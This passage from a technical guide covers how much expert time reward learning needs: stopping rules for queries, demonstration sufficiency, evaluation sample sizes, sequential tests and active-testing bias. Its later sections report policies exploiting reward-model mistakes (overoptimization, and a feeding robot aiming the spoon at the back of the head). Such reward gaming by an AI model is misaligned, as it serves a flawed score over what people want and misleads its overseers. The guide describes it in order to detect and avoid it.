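Suppose a developer decides that ten minutes of a lawyer's time must yield at least 0.10 bits. The best four ten-minute comparisons yield 0.53, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 bits. Subtracting 0.10 from each gives net values of 0.43, 0.20, 0.02 and −0.02, so only the first three are worth asking. A two-minute question that yields only 0.05 bits would still be worth asking, because at the same rate two minutes must yield only 0.02 bits.

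The rule evaluates only the next question. Bıyık and colleagues justify this by proving that, on average, an answer adds no more after other answers than it would have added alone, so if no single question is worth the expert's time, a list of several isn't either. The proof assumes the list is fixed in advance. In principle, an answer can make possible a follow-up question worth more than any available now, and the rule then stops too early.

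The researchers tested the rule on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users. To set the cost, they simulated 100 other users, noted when the learned weights stopped improving, and worked out which cost would have ended the questions at that point. With the average of those costs, the rule came close to the best possible total of information minus cost in all four tasks. Their study with people used a fixed number of questions, so it didn't test the rule.

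A team with one expert could set the cost the same way, since simulated users take none of the expert's time. But bits measure how much the program has learned about the weights, and some of that may never change what the robot does.

### Whether the demonstrations are enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, base the decision on behaviour instead. Their robot estimates its regret, which is

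(best possible reward − robot's reward) / (best possible reward − reward from random actions)

If the best policy earns 10, random actions earn 2 and the robot earns 8, the regret is 25%. The true reward is unknown, so the robot draws many reward functions that fit the demonstrations and calculates its regret under each. It stops asking when about 95% of the results fall below a limit the user sets. To allow for sampling error, the test is slightly stricter. With 100 results sorted from lowest to highest, roughly the 98th must fall below the limit, instead of the 95th.

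A simpler test is to stop when new demonstrations no longer change the policy. In simulations, this was much less accurate, because several demonstrations in a row can teach the same thing. Holding back some demonstrations and checking whether the policy reproduces them was about as accurate as the regret test but required more demonstrations.

Eleven people then taught two simulated tasks with a regret limit of 30%. The robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the situations in one task and 25% in the other, compared with 45% to 69% for the simpler tests. People also rated its behaviour higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of their demonstrations were poor. In simulations, the robot wrongly declared itself ready less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were poor.

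Like the program in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features the person neglected while demonstrating. It picks those that vary widely between demonstrations, says in words which ones it is unsure about, and requests more demonstrations instead of comparisons. The robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones. However, a feature may also vary because the person doesn't care about it, in which case the extra demonstrations are wasted.

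These methods need a reward built from known features. For a large neural network, it is more practical to plot a learning curve by training on a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations and checking whether success is still rising. For *FOMI* (2026), an interface for teaching robots delicate contact, people recorded demonstrations without a robot. Average success was 42% with 25 demonstrations per task, 59% with 50 and 78% with 100. Recording all 100 took about an hour. The last doubling added 19 points, so more demonstrations would probably have helped.

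The same experiments show why a team should compare curves before recording more. Steering the robot produced fewer than half as many demonstrations per minute as recording without it, but 25 of them raised the success rate to 70.5%. Half an hour of steering therefore did better than half an hour of recording without the robot, which yields about 50 demonstrations and a 59% success rate.

A flat learning curve doesn't prove that the data are sufficient, because the new labels may be poor. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the starting data barely changed the reward models' performance, while adding carefully checked comparisons kept improving it.

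In *RLTHF* (2025), people corrected selected labels from an AI model, and the reward model sometimes matched the results of full human labelling before the budget ran out. A team that checks for this after each round can stop early and save the remaining hours.

### How much time to keep for testing

The usual final test is a series of blind comparisons between the new system and the old one. When the two perform about equally well, the margin of error on the win rate is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons.

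| Test comparisons | Margin of error | Time at 2 min each | Time at 10 min each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 1 h | 5 h |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3 h 20 min | 16 h 40 min |
| 400 | ±5 points | 13 h 20 min | 66 h 40 min |

For small tests, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a more accurate formula. If the hospital's new model wins 20 of 30 comparisons, the interval runs from 49% to 81%. That range just includes 50%, so the new model may be no better than the old one.

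Reliably detecting a modest improvement can take more than 100 comparisons. *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of language models that look for themes in text, calculated that 100 comparisons can reliably distinguish a true win rate of about 70% from an even split. With the same number of comparisons and the same kind of test, a model that truly wins 60% of the time would pass only about six times in ten.

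A physician can't make 400 comparisons in ten hours, so the hospital shouldn't expect to confirm a small improvement. Thirty comparisons will usually reveal a severe failure, but if the decision depends on a difference of ten points, the hospital needs several hundred comparisons and more physician time.

When experts grade answers as right or wrong instead, giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question. Suppose two models get 140 and 150 of 200 questions right. Analysing the results as two separate tests gives a difference of 5 points with a margin of error of almost 9. If the models differ on only 20 questions, and the second model is right on 15 of them, analysing the difference on each question reduces the margin to about 4 points, so the improvement is probably real.

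### Stopping a test early

Robot tests are slow because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, and 10 to 60 trials are typical. A team might run 20, check the result and run 20 more if it is close. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that this invalidates an ordinary statistical test, because each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Someone who checks five times at even intervals, accepting a 5% risk of error each time, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

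One test for comparing two policies lets evaluators check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. They choose a total error rate and a maximum number of trials in advance, and the test spreads the permitted error over all the checks. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind. If the two policies are too similar, the test ends without showing which is better.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to human judgments. Its method works like two series of bets, one that model A is better than model B and one that B is better. The bets on A start with $1. With stakes suited to a 70% win rate, each judgment for A multiplies the money by 1.4 and each judgment for B multiplies it by 0.6. If A is no better, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so evaluators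 can check the total after every judgment and declare A the winner once it reaches $20.

If A truly wins 70% of the time, this takes about 36 judgments. With suitable stakes, it takes about 150 if A wins 60% of the time and 600 if A wins 55%. The actual method has to learn the right stakes along the way, so it may need more judgments. The method was combined with a sorting procedure that avoids comparing every pair of models. Together they ranked 17 to 46 models almost as well as using the full data, with about 7% to 22% of the judgments.

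### Why training questions make a poor test

Comparisons used in training can't also be used to test the model. The model has already learned from those answers, so testing on them makes it look better than it is. Active learning also selects hard cases, which makes the model look worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) points out that these errors partly cancel, so a plausible result may still be wrong.

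The second problem also affects new answers if a program chooses the questions. Suppose a model misjudges 2% of 900 easy replies and 40% of 100 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 5.8%. If a program selects 50 of each for a physician to check, the physician will find about 21 mistakes in those 100 replies, more than three times the true rate.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) uses weights to correct for the oversampling of hard replies. If easy replies make up 90% of the collection but 50% of the sample, each counts 1.8 times, and each hard reply counts 0.2 times. In a sample of 100, one mistake among the easy replies and 20 among the hard ones give an estimated error rate of (1 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 100 = 5.8%. The paper's full formula also allows for a program that never picks the same reply twice. Every reply must have some chance of selection,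 so a program that always picks the highest-scoring one has to choose at random now and then.

With such weights, choosing test questions rather than drawing them at random can save labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports accurate estimates of a model's error on four text-classification tasks from few labels. But Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had less success in finding the better of two models. Choosing prompts by uncertainty required fewer judgments than random selection in only 12% to 38% of trials, depending on the data. Having a language model predict which prompts would produce a clear preference required fewer judgments than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials. For a small project, random test questions are simpler and almost as good.

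### Training too hard on too few labels

Testing is especially important when a policy trains against a reward model, because a high score may only mean that the policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against the smaller models. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

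One way to optimize is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true gain followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted numbers. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By the time d reaches 4, the whole gain has disappeared.

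More labels led to higher true scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but training four times on the same labels didn't. The 2,000 threshold comes from one set of language models and doesn't apply to a robot with a few known features, which can learn from dozens of answers.

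Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of labels. Their theory predicts that it grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift from the starting policy, equal to d² in the previous formula. Increasing the labels from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 15%. It would also allow about a third more drift before further optimization becomes risky.

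The experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by another large reward model, not people. The predicted curve fitted the results well, even when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest reward model, a slightly different curve fitted about equally well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

In these experiments, the simulated labeller's score also showed where quality peaked. A real project has to find the peak with expert judgments, by pausing at several points in training to compare the newest answers with earlier ones. Fresh expert comments are collected during the same pauses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends safety tests and prompts designed to provoke failures, which may reveal problems that ordinary questions miss.

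### What more answers can't repair

Suppose a physician judges replies with each patient's list of medicines in view, but the reward model's input includes only the question and the reply. Advice to take ibuprofen may suit 80% of the patients who ask and endanger the rest. Collecting more judgments will only make the model's estimate of that 80% more precise, because it can't distinguish the two groups without the medicine lists. If the hospital kept the lists, developers can add them to the input and retrain the model on the old judgments without using any more of the physician's time.

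Tracking uncertainty doesn't reveal such a gap. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that the usual methods find the most likely candidate reward but don't check whether any candidate is right. In their example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's reward has no feature for that distance.

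The program estimates the person's consistency, β, along with the reward weights. If no weights explain the pushes well, the estimate of β falls, which is a sign that the robot should not draw conclusions from them. The method can misclassify a missing feature as ordinary carelessness, especially when the reward is flexible enough to explain each push separately. Varied corrections make the missing feature easier to detect.

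Once someone has identified the gap, the expert can teach the missing feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020), the person guides the robot from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak. This took less human input than relearning the whole reward from demonstrations.

A reward model can also fail when it has all the necessary information. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task. The models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out choices correctly, but the policies trained using them performed badly.

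| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores the further the spoon moved in that direction, so the policy moved it towards the back of the person's head. The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of attempt, so they couldn't reveal the mistake. Experts therefore need to judge what the trained policy does, as well as new pairs of attempts from the original collection.

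### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward score rises but the expert likes the behaviour less | Over-optimization | Return to the last version the expert preferred, then collect comparisons on the newer behaviour |
| Performance on unrelated tasks falls | Training has changed the policy too much | Return to an earlier version and limit the drift more strictly |
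| The reward model predicts new answers little better than chance | Too few labels, inconsistent answers or missing information | Repeat some questions to find out which |
| Several reward models agree with each other but not with the expert | The same gap in their data or features | Check random cases, then add the missing examples or feature |

A team can run automatically graded tests on each saved version of the policy to detect a loss of general ability, like the one in some of Oh and colleagues' runs, without an expert.

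When a reward model's accuracy is close to chance, the physician can answer 20 earlier questions again. If 18 answers stay the same, the physician is consistent, and the problem is probably too few labels or missing information. To help tell which, the team can also train the model on half the labels. If accuracy is higher with the full set, that suggests more labels would help. If only 11 answers stay the same, the pairs are too similar or the instructions too vague, and the team should fix that before asking more questions.

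Mistakes are hardest to notice when all the reward models make them. Combining several models can reduce over-optimization, but not when it comes from a shared mistake. Active learning that selects cases where the models disagree won't find these mistakes, but random checks like the hospital's can. If a mistake affects 5% of replies, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected reply, and the physician can check the sample in two hours at two minutes per reply.
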